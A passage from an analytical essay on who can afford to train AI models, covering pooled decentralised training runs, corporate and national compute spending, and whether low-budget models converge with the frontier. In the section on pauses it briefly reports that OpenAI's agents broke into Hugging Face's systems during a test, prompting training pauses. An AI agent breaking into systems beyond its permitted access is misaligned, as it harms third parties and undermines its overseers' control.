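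The company Pluralis divides a model by layers instead. It cut its 8.6-billion-parameter model, Pluralis-8B, into seven consecutive stages. Each stage needs about 20 gigabytes of memory on average, which fits on a gaming graphics card. A coordinating program sends a piece of text to a machine with the first stage, passes the output to a machine with the second, and continues through to the last. The error signal travels back along the same route. Many machines hold copies of each stage, and the program gives more work to the faster ones and skips any that have dropped out. Every 20 steps, machines with the same stage average 5 per cent of their parameters in the background.

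The data that passes between stages would normally overwhelm a home connection, so Pluralis compresses it about a hundredfold. Avraham and colleagues point out that communication between stages gets easier as models grow. Doubling the width of every layer doubles the data sent between stages but quadruples the computation within each, so a machine has more time to send each bit. However, a trillion-parameter model on gaming cards would need at least 500 stages, and the data for every piece of text would have to cross the internet at each boundary. Processing more text at once can hide the delay but takes more coordination.

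Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, because most of the work is generating attempts at problems. A machine that only does this needs enough memory to run the model, not to train it, and its copy of the model can be a few training steps out of date. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that the company Prime Intellect trained this way on a network that anyone could join. More than 800 nodes took part, and those generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model. But the project started from QwQ-32B, which Alibaba had already trained. Prime Intellect trained the next model in the series, INTELLECT-3, in a conventional cluster.

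### What the pools have trained

The table lists the main runs that started from random parameters, with Meta's Llama 2 for comparison. The fifth column shows what each run's compute would cost at 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. The MMLU scores come from Lidin and colleagues, who gave the models no example questions, and random guessing would score 25 per cent.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Cost of that compute | MMLU |
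|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 120,000 dollars | 32.7% |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 580,000 dollars | 24.2% |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10²² FLOP | 60,000 dollars | – |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 950,000 dollars | 67.1% |
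| Llama 2 70B (2023), centralised | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.7 million dollars | 65.6% |

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 showed that DiLoCo works across continents. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) says that the nodes trained alone for 38 minutes at a time and then typically spent just under 8 minutes exchanging results. When all the nodes were in the United States, the exchange took less than 2 minutes. The run survived nodes joining and leaving, but when 4 of 12 disappeared at once, the team had to go back to a saved copy. Epoch AI estimates INTELLECT-1's score on its Capabilities Index at about 98, similar to that of a small Alibaba coding model with 1.5 billion parameters and 50 points below Kimi K2.5.

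Consilience 40B did no better than guessing on MMLU, at least in this test by a competitor. Its developer, Nous Research, ended the training run after 1.2 trillion tokens. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* says the company had proved that the method works and would move "from provability to performance". For its next model, Hermes 4.3, Nous used its network to post-train an open-weight model from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

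The Pluralis-8B training run lasted 40 days and used 330 contributor nodes, which joined 669 times and left 607 times in total. Avraham and colleagues report that the loss stayed close to that of a centralised run, and that the pool processed 63 per cent as much text per unit of computing power as a set of H100s would have.

Covenant-72B is the most capable of the four, judging by these scores. It slightly outscored Llama 2 70B on MMLU with a little over half the compute, though Llama 2 was ahead on five of the other six tests. Covenant-72B is also newer, and had the advantage of better web text and a final stage of pre-training on a selection that included mathematics and worked instructions. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024. *Apertus* (2025) puts the compute for a Swiss model of about the same size, trained on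 a public supercomputer, at 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 14 times as much as Covenant-72B used.

### How Covenant-72B ended, and what followed

Covenant AI let anyone with suitable hardware contribute, so it had to guard against people who sent useless or copied updates. A checking program applied a sample of updates to the model and measured whether the loss fell. If an update lowered the loss more on random text than on the text assigned to its sender, the sender lost points. On average, 24 contributors were active at a time, and about 17 had their updates accepted. Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network, rewarded contributors in its own tokens.

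The model was complete by March 2026. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI ended the partnership behind it by leaving Bittensor on 9 April. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling a supposedly leaderless network and of suspending token payments to the project. Steeves did not address the accusations directly. Bittensor's token fell 15 per cent within two hours, which would have cut the value of every contributor's reward by the same proportion.

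Steeves then promised to train a trillion-parameter model, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live*. The model that appeared in August had 8.6 billion. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* explains that participants competed instead of pooling their machines. Each took the current best model, trained it further alone, and became "king" if the result had a clearly lower loss. Only 203 of 2,163 challenges succeeded, so most of the challengers' work never reached the final model. Its developers report 75.3 per cent on MMLU, well above Covenant-72B's score, but nobody has reproduced this. They have not named the training text or said whether they checked it for test questions.

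No pooled pre-training run larger than Covenant-72B appears to have finished since. Victor reports in *Bittensor This Week* that a developer demonstrated training a 176-billion-parameter model across four nodes in May, but that was not a full run. In September, Pluralis trained a 13-billion-parameter model on only 62 billion tokens to test its software.

### Whose computers are they?

Most of these runs did not use home computers. INTELLECT-1 ran on up to 14 machines with eight H100s each, in up to eight data centres. Its 30 sponsors included individuals and companies such as Hugging Face. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes nodes "spread out through data centers".

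Covenant-72B probably needed data-centre connections as well as data-centre chips. Lidin and colleagues report that each exchange took 70 seconds, with each node's downloads limited to 500 megabits per second. But by their compression figures, a node had to download about 300 gigabits from 19 others, which would take ten minutes at that speed. The numbers fit if the limit applied separately to each of a node's eight chips, giving the node 4 gigabits per second in total, which few homes have.

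Pluralis comes closest to pooling home machines, although its *What is Agora?* says its runs also include cloud machines and chips from rental marketplaces. The company ran the first and last stages of Pluralis-8B on cloud machines, along with the services that admitted contributors and saved the model. Soon after it began admitting outsiders, its public dashboard showed that its own machines still supplied 92 per cent of the compute. The outsiders' share presumably rose later.

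Pooled home machines also supply surprisingly little compute. An earlier Pluralis run, in 2025, trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on 36.6 billion tokens, using what Pluralis says were more than 1,700 consumer-grade cards. By the usual formula, that is 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would cost about 3,300 dollars to rent, or 2 dollars per card. Many of the cards were probably connected only briefly. Even in Pluralis-8B, the compute was worth at most 180 dollars per contributor node. A card drawing 400 watts for all 40 days of that run would use about 77 dollars of electricity at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. A small builder with 60,000 dollars could have rented the compute used for Pluralis-8B without having to coordinate contributors.

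### How large could a pool become?

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest pooled runs used about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4. It also found that pooled runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends held, the pools would gain on the frontier fourfold a year and close a thousandfold gap in

ln(1,000) / ln(20/5) ≈ 5 years

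Epoch AI's own figure is five and a half years, or mid-2031. Covenant-72B falls well below the trend. Twenty-fold annual growth from Consilience 40B would have led to a training run of about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by October 2026, seven times the compute used for Covenant-72B.

Growth this fast also cannot continue indefinitely, and Epoch AI uses two earlier networks to estimate its limit. Folding@home, whose volunteers simulate proteins for medical research, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. In 100 days, a pool that fast could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the size of GPT-4's. Such a run would cross the European Union's threshold for systemic risk, but regulators would have no single data centre to inspect. The second network is Bitcoin, whose mining equipment is worth about 30 billion dollars. The same amount spent on AI chips would pay for a site able to train a model with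 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, several times Grok 4's compute.

From these cases, Epoch AI concludes that pooled runs could grow 50- to 5,000-fold and that the current rate of growth could last three to six years. But at the current rate of 20-fold a year, the pools would reach those limits in 1.3 to 2.8 years. Three to six years would be correct only if they grew fourfold a year, which is the rate at which they are gaining on the frontier. On Epoch AI's own assumptions, the pools would reach their limit between spring 2027 and late 2028, well before they caught up. This strengthens its main conclusion that they will not reach the frontier this decade.

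Both comparisons also make pooled training look more promising than it is. Folding@home reached its peak early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when volunteers had an unusually good reason to help, and its machines could work on separate pieces of a problem with little communication. Millions of people seem unlikely to donate electricity to train a model that is worse than one they can already download.

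Bitcoin miners contribute because they are paid, and Jaghouar and colleagues argue that a token for AI training could attract money in the same way. They note that Bitcoin grew from a few personal computers to more than 10 gigawatts in 12 years. But most of that growth took place at industrial sites like those run by IREN, the mining company whose costs Epoch AI uses to value the network. The world has about 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power, and the largest data centre holds less than 2 per cent of it, so there is plenty of hardware to attract. Most of it belongs to companies that can already rent it out, so a pool would have to match the market price. Avraham and colleagues hope to pay contributors from the model's earnings, which requires a model good enough to sell. They would protect those earnings by making sure that no participant ever holds all the parameters and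 can give them away.

The large programmes can use these methods too. Google's researchers developed DiLoCo, and a company can use it to link data centres it already owns over fast private cables, without having to check work done by strangers' computers.

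## What states and companies can and cannot buy

Governments once owned the largest machines suitable for training AI. In 2019 the largest was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, which had 27,648 Nvidia chips and cost about 200 million dollars. By March 2025 the largest was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips, hardware worth about 7 billion dollars and more than 50 times Summit's performance. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a dataset of about 500 systems, companies' share of total computing power rose from less than 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60 per cent to 15 per cent. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing, but the real shift was probably larger, because governments tend to disclose more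 about their machines than companies do.

A state's wealth is a poor guide to the size of its training programme. The best public machine in the dataset, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22 per cent of the performance of Colossus, the best private one. The performance of leading company systems was growing 2.7-fold a year, and that of leading public systems 1.9-fold. If those rates have continued, the best public machine now has about an eighth of the performance of the best private one. National laboratories also divide their machines' time among many kinds of science.

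A government can instead rent chips from a cloud company or ask its own companies for help, but few countries have companies with enough hardware. The American systems in the dataset had the computing power of 850,000 H100s, compared with 50,000 for those in the European Union.

### What the largest companies spend

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet own much of the world's AI hardware. In February, Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026) added up their capital spending plans for the year. Malik's *Microsoft, Meta And Google Just Silenced AI Spending Critics* (2026) did the same in April, and Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) includes the later revisions.

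| Forecast made in | Combined capital spending for 2026 |
|---|---|
| February | about 650 billion dollars |
| April | up to 725 billion dollars |
| July | 720 to 745 billion dollars |
| October | 720 to 740 billion dollars |

In the third quarter the four companies spent more than $210 billion, or about $2.3 billion a day. At that rate, they spend the estimated cost of Grok 4's training run, $490 million, in about five hours.

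But capital spending covers more than training. The servers and buildings it pays for also support search engines, advertising and cloud services, and outside customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, use much of the capacity. Google puts about 65 per cent of its infrastructure spending into servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, and the rest into data centres. OpenAI's compute budget of roughly 50 billion dollars for 2026 is a better measure of what one large programme can use, although it also includes serving customers.

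The companies are also running short of spare cash. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* finds that these four and Oracle spent 230.4 billion dollars on property and equipment in their latest quarter, 31.8 billion more than the cash their businesses generated. Only Microsoft did not have to use savings or outside money. In a Bank of America survey in November, 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one of the big cloud companies to announce a cut within six months.

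The market research firm TrendForce, by contrast, forecasts that nine American and Chinese cloud companies will raise their spending from 957 billion dollars in 2026 to more than 1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Companies with negative cash flow can keep spending by borrowing, but further growth in their spending then depends on the patience of lenders and shareholders.

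### What states have built

Public model projects have been far smaller than corporate ones, and even rich countries have so far spent little compared with the largest companies. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) concludes that building frontier models is not a realistic near-term goal for most developing countries.

Abu Dhabi came closest to the frontier early on. Its government-funded Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B in September 2023. The model had 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which required 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On many tests it scored between OpenAI's GPT-3.5, released in 2022, and GPT-4, released six months before Falcon 180B.

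Switzerland's Apertus, from 2025, had different aims. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre trained it on up to 4,096 chips, using text in 1,811 languages, about 40 per cent of it not in English. The compute would have cost about 13 million dollars at the price per FLOP used so far. The team left out web pages whose owners had, by January 2025, asked AI companies not to collect them, including copies made before the request. It also changed the training objective to stop the model from memorising long passages. *Apertus* reports that the model was the strongest fully open one on multilingual tests, where "fully open" means that the developer publishes the training data and code as well as the parameters. This claim does not extend to the best commercial models. An appendix to the report lists Swiss data that the team did not use in pre-training, so Apertus does not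 show how much a country's own archives could add.

A public model can be useful even if it isn't close to the frontier. Hugging Face points out that privacy rules and other regulations prevent some hospitals, banks and manufacturers from using models that run in another region. For them, a weaker model they can inspect and run themselves may be the better choice.

South Korea, by contrast, aimed to approach the frontier. Its government lends chips to teams of companies and eliminates teams in rounds. In August 2026 it promised each of the three remaining teams about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips. *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026) reports that an official valued this at 40 billion won, or 30 million dollars, per team for six months. The chips would provide each team with about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, including experiments and failed runs.

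| Project | Training compute | A leading model of the time | How much more compute the leading model used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B (2023) | 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | GPT-4 | about 6 times |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Grok 4 | 74 times |
| One Korean team (2026) | 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in public support | GPT-6 Astra | about 65 times |

Between Falcon and the Korean contest, the public compute behind one project rose about fourfold, while the compute behind a leading model rose almost fiftyfold. The Korean teams can add their own chips, so their compute may be closer to that of the leading models than the table shows.

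The European Union is planning hardware on a larger scale. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to raise 20 billion euros for "AI gigafactories", sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each. That is half as many chips as Colossus had in March 2025, though the gigafactories' chips would be newer. Researchers and companies would share each site.

### South Korea changes course

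Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, reports that the Korean contest began in June 2025 with the goal of producing a domestic model with at least 95 per cent of the performance of the leading global models. Four teams reached the August 2026 evaluation. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reports that the start-up Motif Technologies scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index with Motif 3, which put it tenth in the world. The leader, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 on the same firm's index, so by a simple ratio Motif reached 78 per cent of the leader's score.

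The government then eliminated Motif. Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, expert judgement for 35 and users' opinions for 25. The first and fourth teams were within 5 points of each other in every category, and officials explained that Motif had done slightly worse on usability. A ministry that wants factories and public offices to use the model has good reason to consider usability. But anyone trying only to build the most capable Korean model would probably have kept Motif.

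Officials have since concluded that the contest was too small for its original goal. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*, Second Vice Science Minister Ryu Je-myung says the gap has widened since Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April. The government now plans a separate frontier programme. The Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026) puts the public investment at 4.7 trillion won (3.5 billion dollars), an amount the four American companies spend in a day and a half. Participating companies must match the public investment.

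Of this money, 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. That is about 290,000 dollars per chip, so the sum probably also covers servers, buildings or running costs. If each chip does the work of five to ten H100s, the 10,000 could repeat Grok 4's training run in three and a half to seven months. Another 800 billion won, nearly 600 million dollars, is for training data, enough for about two dozen one-year licences like the one Amazon reportedly agreed with the New York Times. Even so, the stated aim is to compete with the leading Chinese open models, which anyone can already download.

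The science minister first proposed the programme in July 2026. The budget still needed the National Assembly's approval in October, and development would start in February or March 2027. If training compute at the frontier keeps growing fivefold a year, it will have almost tripled between the proposal and the start. Keeping the old contest alongside the new programme may also waste money. In The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026), Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University warns against buying datasets and other resources twice.

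### How large could a national project be?

A state could do far more if it treated AI as the United States treated the atomic bomb or the Moon landing. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated what such a project could train by the end of 2027. At its peak the Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of American national income, equivalent to 122 billion dollars a year today. The Apollo programme took 0.8 per cent, or 244 billion. With Apollo's budget for three years, their calculation is

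0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The 0.8 is the share of spending that goes on hardware. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, with chips delivering 1.3 times as much performance per dollar each year as the year before. An H100 performs 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second for each dollar of its price, and a 100-day run lasts 8.64 million seconds. The last two numbers are 40 per cent utilisation and a doubling of speed from less precise, 8-bit arithmetic.

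They also extrapolated Nvidia's US sales, assuming the project took over most of the chips. They arrived at the equivalent of 27 million H100s and 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. With the same utilisation and arithmetic as above, I get about 1.9 × 10²⁹, which is closer to their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹. The headline figure would be 400 times Grok 4's training compute and 400 million times what a small builder can buy for $1,000.

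The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City's average use of 5.7. Power plants above 3 gigawatts usually take about five years to build. But American utilities already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it put its own orders first, to direct power to the project. Berg and Ho therefore expect the supply of chips to limit the project more than the supply of power.

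They assume ample money and political support, but warn that a war over Taiwan might prompt such a project and also cut off its chip supply. Buying on this scale would push up prices. Developers also need time for intermediate runs before they can trust a method at hundreds of times the previous scale.

They do not discuss a larger problem, the shortage of text. Under the 20-to-1 rule, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 820 trillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues estimate the effective stock of public text at about 300 trillion. The project would have to produce a lot of synthetic text or use much of its compute for reinforcement learning. Even with enough text, 400 times Grok 4's compute would cut the reducible loss only about 2.5-fold, according to the original Chinchilla constants.

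The money no longer looks extraordinary, since the four companies' capital spending in 2026 is about three times the Apollo figure, although it is spread across rivals and many uses. A government could add the power to combine their hardware. Berg and Ho estimate that this alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and bring its training runs forward by about a year. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* found that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP were likely to be feasible by 2030 without a national project, so the full effort would save two or three years. Outside the United States, probably only China has companies with enough hardware for a government to try something similar.

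### Competing with a tenth of the compute

Most serious competitors are laboratories with good researchers and several times less compute than the leaders, rather than national projects or small builders. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. By the original Chinchilla constants, a developer with a tenth of the compute ends up with a reducible loss about 1.4 times as high. This handicap is much smaller than a small builder's, but it can determine who has the most capable model.

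Epoch AI considers whether such a laboratory could make up the difference by inventing better methods. Scarcity does encourage efficiency. DeepSeek, for instance, devised a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute and a form of attention that needs less memory. A laboratory with small runs can also take risks that would be very expensive in a billion-dollar run.

Testing a new method at scale takes compute, and some methods help more in larger runs. Leading companies can also pay researchers more. A junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for living costs. Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. This record suggests, but does not prove, that the inventions needed the compute.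 Epoch AI thinks the leaders are more likely to innovate faster than the followers, and I find that convincing for methods that only large experiments can test.

Copying is easier than inventing, but it takes time, and rich developers can copy too. According to a rumour that Epoch AI repeats, Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of the announcement of o1. If so, a rich follower can copy faster than most poor ones. The academics who imitated AlphaFold 2 used perhaps half as much compute as DeepMind, but their program scored 80.3 on a standard measure of accuracy, while the original scored 90.2. Epoch AI concludes that neither invention nor copying is enough to overcome a tenfold gap, and considers distillation more important.

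The best counter-example is DeepSeek's R1, which followed OpenAI's o1 by four months and came close to it on some tests. Epoch AI guesses that training o1 took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times its estimate for R1, but calls the o1 figure speculative. However, reasoning was a new and unusually large improvement, and OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

A tenfold gap can also be expressed as a delay. Suppose frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, methods improve by a factor *g* a year, and the follower always has the same methods as the leader. It then reaches the leader's earlier level after

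ln(10) / (ln(5) + ln(*g*)) years

This is about ten months if *g* is 3 and seven months if *g* is 10. The measured lag of open-weight models is shorter, at four to six months on the Capabilities Index, although their developers often have less than a tenth of the leaders' compute. The followers therefore seem to close part of the gap, probably through distillation, though training to do well on public benchmarks may explain some of it. For a buyer who does not need the newest capability, a delay of several months may matter less than the price. Epoch AI notes that Chinese models are among the most popular on OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies.

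### Chips, power and pauses

A company with a large budget may still be unable to spend it on time. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by 5 billion dollars in October because other companies were late delivering data-centre capacity. Big buyers also reserve supplies well ahead. Fitzgerald reports that at the end of September Google had committed to 924 billion dollars of future purchases. A government that decides to buy chips next year has to compete with such orders.

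American export controls restrict Chinese companies from buying the best chips, however much they offer to pay, and Chinese manufacturers cannot yet make enough equivalents. Some companies get around the controls by renting chips abroad through the cloud or by smuggling chips into China. Epoch AI thinks the compute gap between the United States and China is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years but is much less sure about the longer term. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has suggested that the gap in capability may already be widening.

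Electricity is likely to be a tighter limit than chips unless a government can redirect power supplies. Pilz and colleagues calculate that, on past trends, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, about as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. They suggest companies may spread training runs across several sites, which would make methods such as DiLoCo more useful to large programmes.

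Large programmes sometimes pause training for safety reasons too. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI says it paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held its largest planned training run until 28 August. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models again and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

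A two-week pause would use up about a ninth of a four-month lead, so it would change little. A pause of several months could let a rival that kept training catch up. Followers that rely on the leader's newest models as teachers would gain less, because they would have to wait for those models too.

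## Whether the gap closes or persists

A pause of several months can decide a race between two companies, but it makes little difference to someone with a millionth of their compute. That person's best hope is that extra compute will eventually improve models very little. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues argue that this will happen, and that someone who spends a constant $1,000 a year on training will end up with a model nearly as good as the best, even if the leading developers keep multiplying their budgets. They call such low-budget models "meek".

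### The convergence argument

The argument starts from the scaling law, in which reducible loss falls as a power of compute, and assumes that everyone shares the same technical progress. Each year, chips deliver 1.4 times as much compute per dollar (g_h), and better methods make each FLOP 2.8 times as effective (g_a). Leading developers also increase their spending 3.57-fold each year (g_i), which is the fivefold annual growth in training compute divided by the 1.4-fold improvement in chips.

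The small builder's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the frontier's 14-fold. If both start with compute C₀, the difference between their losses after t years is

gap = A × ((g_h × g_a)^t × C₀)^−α − A × ((g_h × g_a × g_i)^t × C₀)^−α

with A = 1070 and α = 0.155. The small builder's reducible loss shrinks by 19 per cent a year and the frontier's by 34 per cent. The gap starts at zero, widens as the frontier pulls ahead, and narrows again once the frontier has little loss left to remove. Setting the derivative to zero gives the date of the peak:

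t = ln(ln(g_h × g_a × g_i) / ln(g_h × g_a)) / (α × ln(g_i)) ≈ 3.3 years

This formula does not include the starting budget, so the peak comes 3.3 years after the budgets diverge, whatever their initial size. By then the frontier spends about 70 times as much as the small builder. Murray's *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems* gives roughly five years for the same simulation, which does not match the formula. Changing the exponent to 0.057, from Kaplan's older scaling law, delays the peak to about nine years.

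Gundlach and colleagues count from the year when a given budget could last pay for a leading model. For 1,000 dollars, they put that year at 2017, so by their model the frontier's advantage over a developer with that budget peaked around 2020.

People who only run models should catch up much faster. The paper assumes that the price of running a model of given quality falls ninefold a year, so a user with a fixed budget can run a model nine times as large each year. Under the 20-to-1 rule, training compute grows with the square of model size, so a model nine times as large takes 81 times the training compute. That outpaces the frontier's 14-fold growth, so the user can soon run the best model there is, provided somebody has trained it and made it available.

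The evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best MMLU-Pro score overall with the best score among models priced at 50 cents to a dollar per million tokens, and the two converged quickly. They had no figures for training compute, so they used the number of parameters as a rough substitute. By that measure the gap was constant or growing, and they call the data inconclusive. For models with 7 billion parameters, the theory predicts that the gap will peak around 2027, so even a growing gap would not yet contradict it. The largest gap they observed, in 2023 and 2024, did not fit the predicted path.

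### Ten more years from today's gap

At these growth rates, a million-fold difference in spending takes about 11 years to build up, so the gap between a thousand-dollar and a billion-dollar run should be well past its peak. The table extends the figures for both sides by another decade.

| Years from now | Cost of the frontier run | Small builder's reducible loss | Frontier's reducible loss | Gap | Ratio |
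|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 billion dollars | 0.66 | 0.078 | 0.58 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 580 billion dollars | 0.23 | 0.010 | 0.22 | 23 |
| 10 | 340 trillion dollars | 0.080 | 0.0013 | 0.08 | 61 |

After ten years, the difference between the small builder's loss and the frontier's has nearly disappeared, but the ratio of their losses above the floor is seven times what it is now. Nobody could check that later ratio by measuring loss on ordinary text, because the uncertainty in the loss floor, about 0.03, is more than 20 times the frontier's remaining 0.0013. The evidence would have to come from error rates on tasks with clear answers.

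Benchmark scores can follow either pattern for a long time. The next table shows the frontier's lead in percentage points, calculated from the same losses with the earlier formula for accuracy, e^(−L × T).

| Years from now | Answer of 1 token | Answer of 10 tokens | Answer of 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 46 | 2 |
| 5 | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| 10 | 8 | 54 | 92 |

The small builder is already catching up on short answers. On 50-token answers, both models fail almost every time today, and the lead is still growing after ten years. Gundlach and colleagues similarly found that large developers kept their advantage longer when a task required more correct exam answers in a row. The lead in all three columns must eventually fall to zero, because no score can exceed 100 per cent, but that may happen long after any date that matters to a builder or a regulator.

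### Measures with and without a ceiling

All three convergence researchers also worked on *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, in which Fogelson and colleagues ask which measures of performance converge. They consider two developers whose compute grows exponentially at different rates, and they assume only that performance changes smoothly and never gets worse with more compute. (A developer who trains a worse model can keep the old one.)

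If the measure is bounded, the gap always closes, because both developers' compute grows without limit and so both approach the best attainable level.

An unbounded measure converges only if it grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Compute grows exponentially, so its logarithm rises steadily. At the rates above, ln C rises by 2.64 a year for the frontier and by 1.37 for the small builder. The difference between the two values of ln C keeps growing, but their ratio settles at 1.93. Taking the logarithm again turns this constant ratio into a constant difference, so on a measure equal to log log C the frontier's lead would settle at ln 1.93, or 0.66. The lead shrinks to zero on a measure that grows more slowly and increases on one that grows faster. The proof also needs a technical condition that rules out measures whose growth keeps speeding up and slowing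 down.

Increasing C a millionfold, from 5 × 10²⁰ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, raises log log C only from 3.86 to 4.12. For most practical purposes, then, the gap closes if performance has a ceiling and persists if it does not.

A ceiling can close the gap, though, only if it limits performance itself and not just the measurement scale. Chess-style ratings have no upper limit, but in some board games a program's rating levels off as it gets more computing time per move, so a rival with less computing time can catch up.

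### Chess, error rates and long tasks

The same skill often has a bounded and an unbounded measure. In chess, win rate is bounded and Bradley–Terry strength is unbounded. A player's chance of winning is her strength divided by the combined strength of both players. Suppose a human champion has a strength of 1, a cheap program 99 and an expensive program 9,999. The cheap program beats the champion 99 per cent of the time and the expensive one 99.99 per cent, a difference few people would notice. But when the programs play each other, the expensive one wins about 99 per cent of the games. A budget smartphone can now beat any human at chess, so cheap programs have caught up for the purpose of beating humans.

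Reliability works similarly when measured in nines, where 99 per cent accuracy is two nines and 99.9 per cent is three. Because rare errors shrink in proportion to the reducible loss, each additional nine takes 10^(1/0.155), or 2.8 million, times as much compute. A million-fold advantage in compute therefore adds 0.93 nines. If spending follows the ten-year table, the lead grows to 1.8 nines, even though the difference in percentage points shrinks.

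Task length has no ceiling either. METR measures how long a task takes skilled people if a model completes it half the time. Suppose a task has n steps, the model fails each step independently with probability ε, and the user wants an overall success rate of q. Then

n = ln(q) / ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln(q) / ε

If the small builder's model fails 1 per cent of steps, it can complete 69-step tasks half the time. The frontier model's error rate is 8.5 times lower, so it can complete 589-step tasks equally often. After ten years on the table's path, these lengths rise to 576 steps for the small builder's model and about 35,000 for the frontier model. If a person needs a minute per step, the small builder's model has gone from one hour of work to almost ten, and the frontier model from ten hours to about 15 working weeks. The frontier's lead in task length has grown from 8.5-fold to 61-fold, matching the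 ratio of losses.

This calculation probably understates the frontier's advantage. At the assumed rates, the length of the tasks frontier models can complete would grow only 1.5-fold a year. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on the subject, extrapolates from a doubling time of 218 days, or 3.2-fold a year. Models can notice and correct their own mistakes, and post-training improves performance on long tasks in ways the loss on web text does not capture.

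Fogelson and colleagues therefore also start from METR's trend instead of the loss. They assume that the frontier's task length doubles every seven months and that a developer with fixed spending follows the same path at 55 per cent of the speed. Both start at the same task length in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Their published constants give the following results.

| Start of year | Task length, frontier | Task length, fixed budget | Success on 4-hour tasks, frontier | Success on 4-hour tasks, fixed budget |
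|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 30 hours | 2.3 hours | 85% | 38% |
| 2030 | 318 hours | 8 hours | 98% | 65% |
| 2035 | 121,000 hours | 218 hours | almost 100% | 97% |

A programmer who checks an agent's work every four hours would see the largest difference around 2028 and hardly any by 2035, while one who wants to hand over the longest possible project would see the difference grow every year. Fogelson and colleagues call these figures stylised estimates, and the last row, in which a frontier model completes 60 working years of effort, is hard to take literally. The example also fixes the budget at GPT-4's level, which no small builder has.

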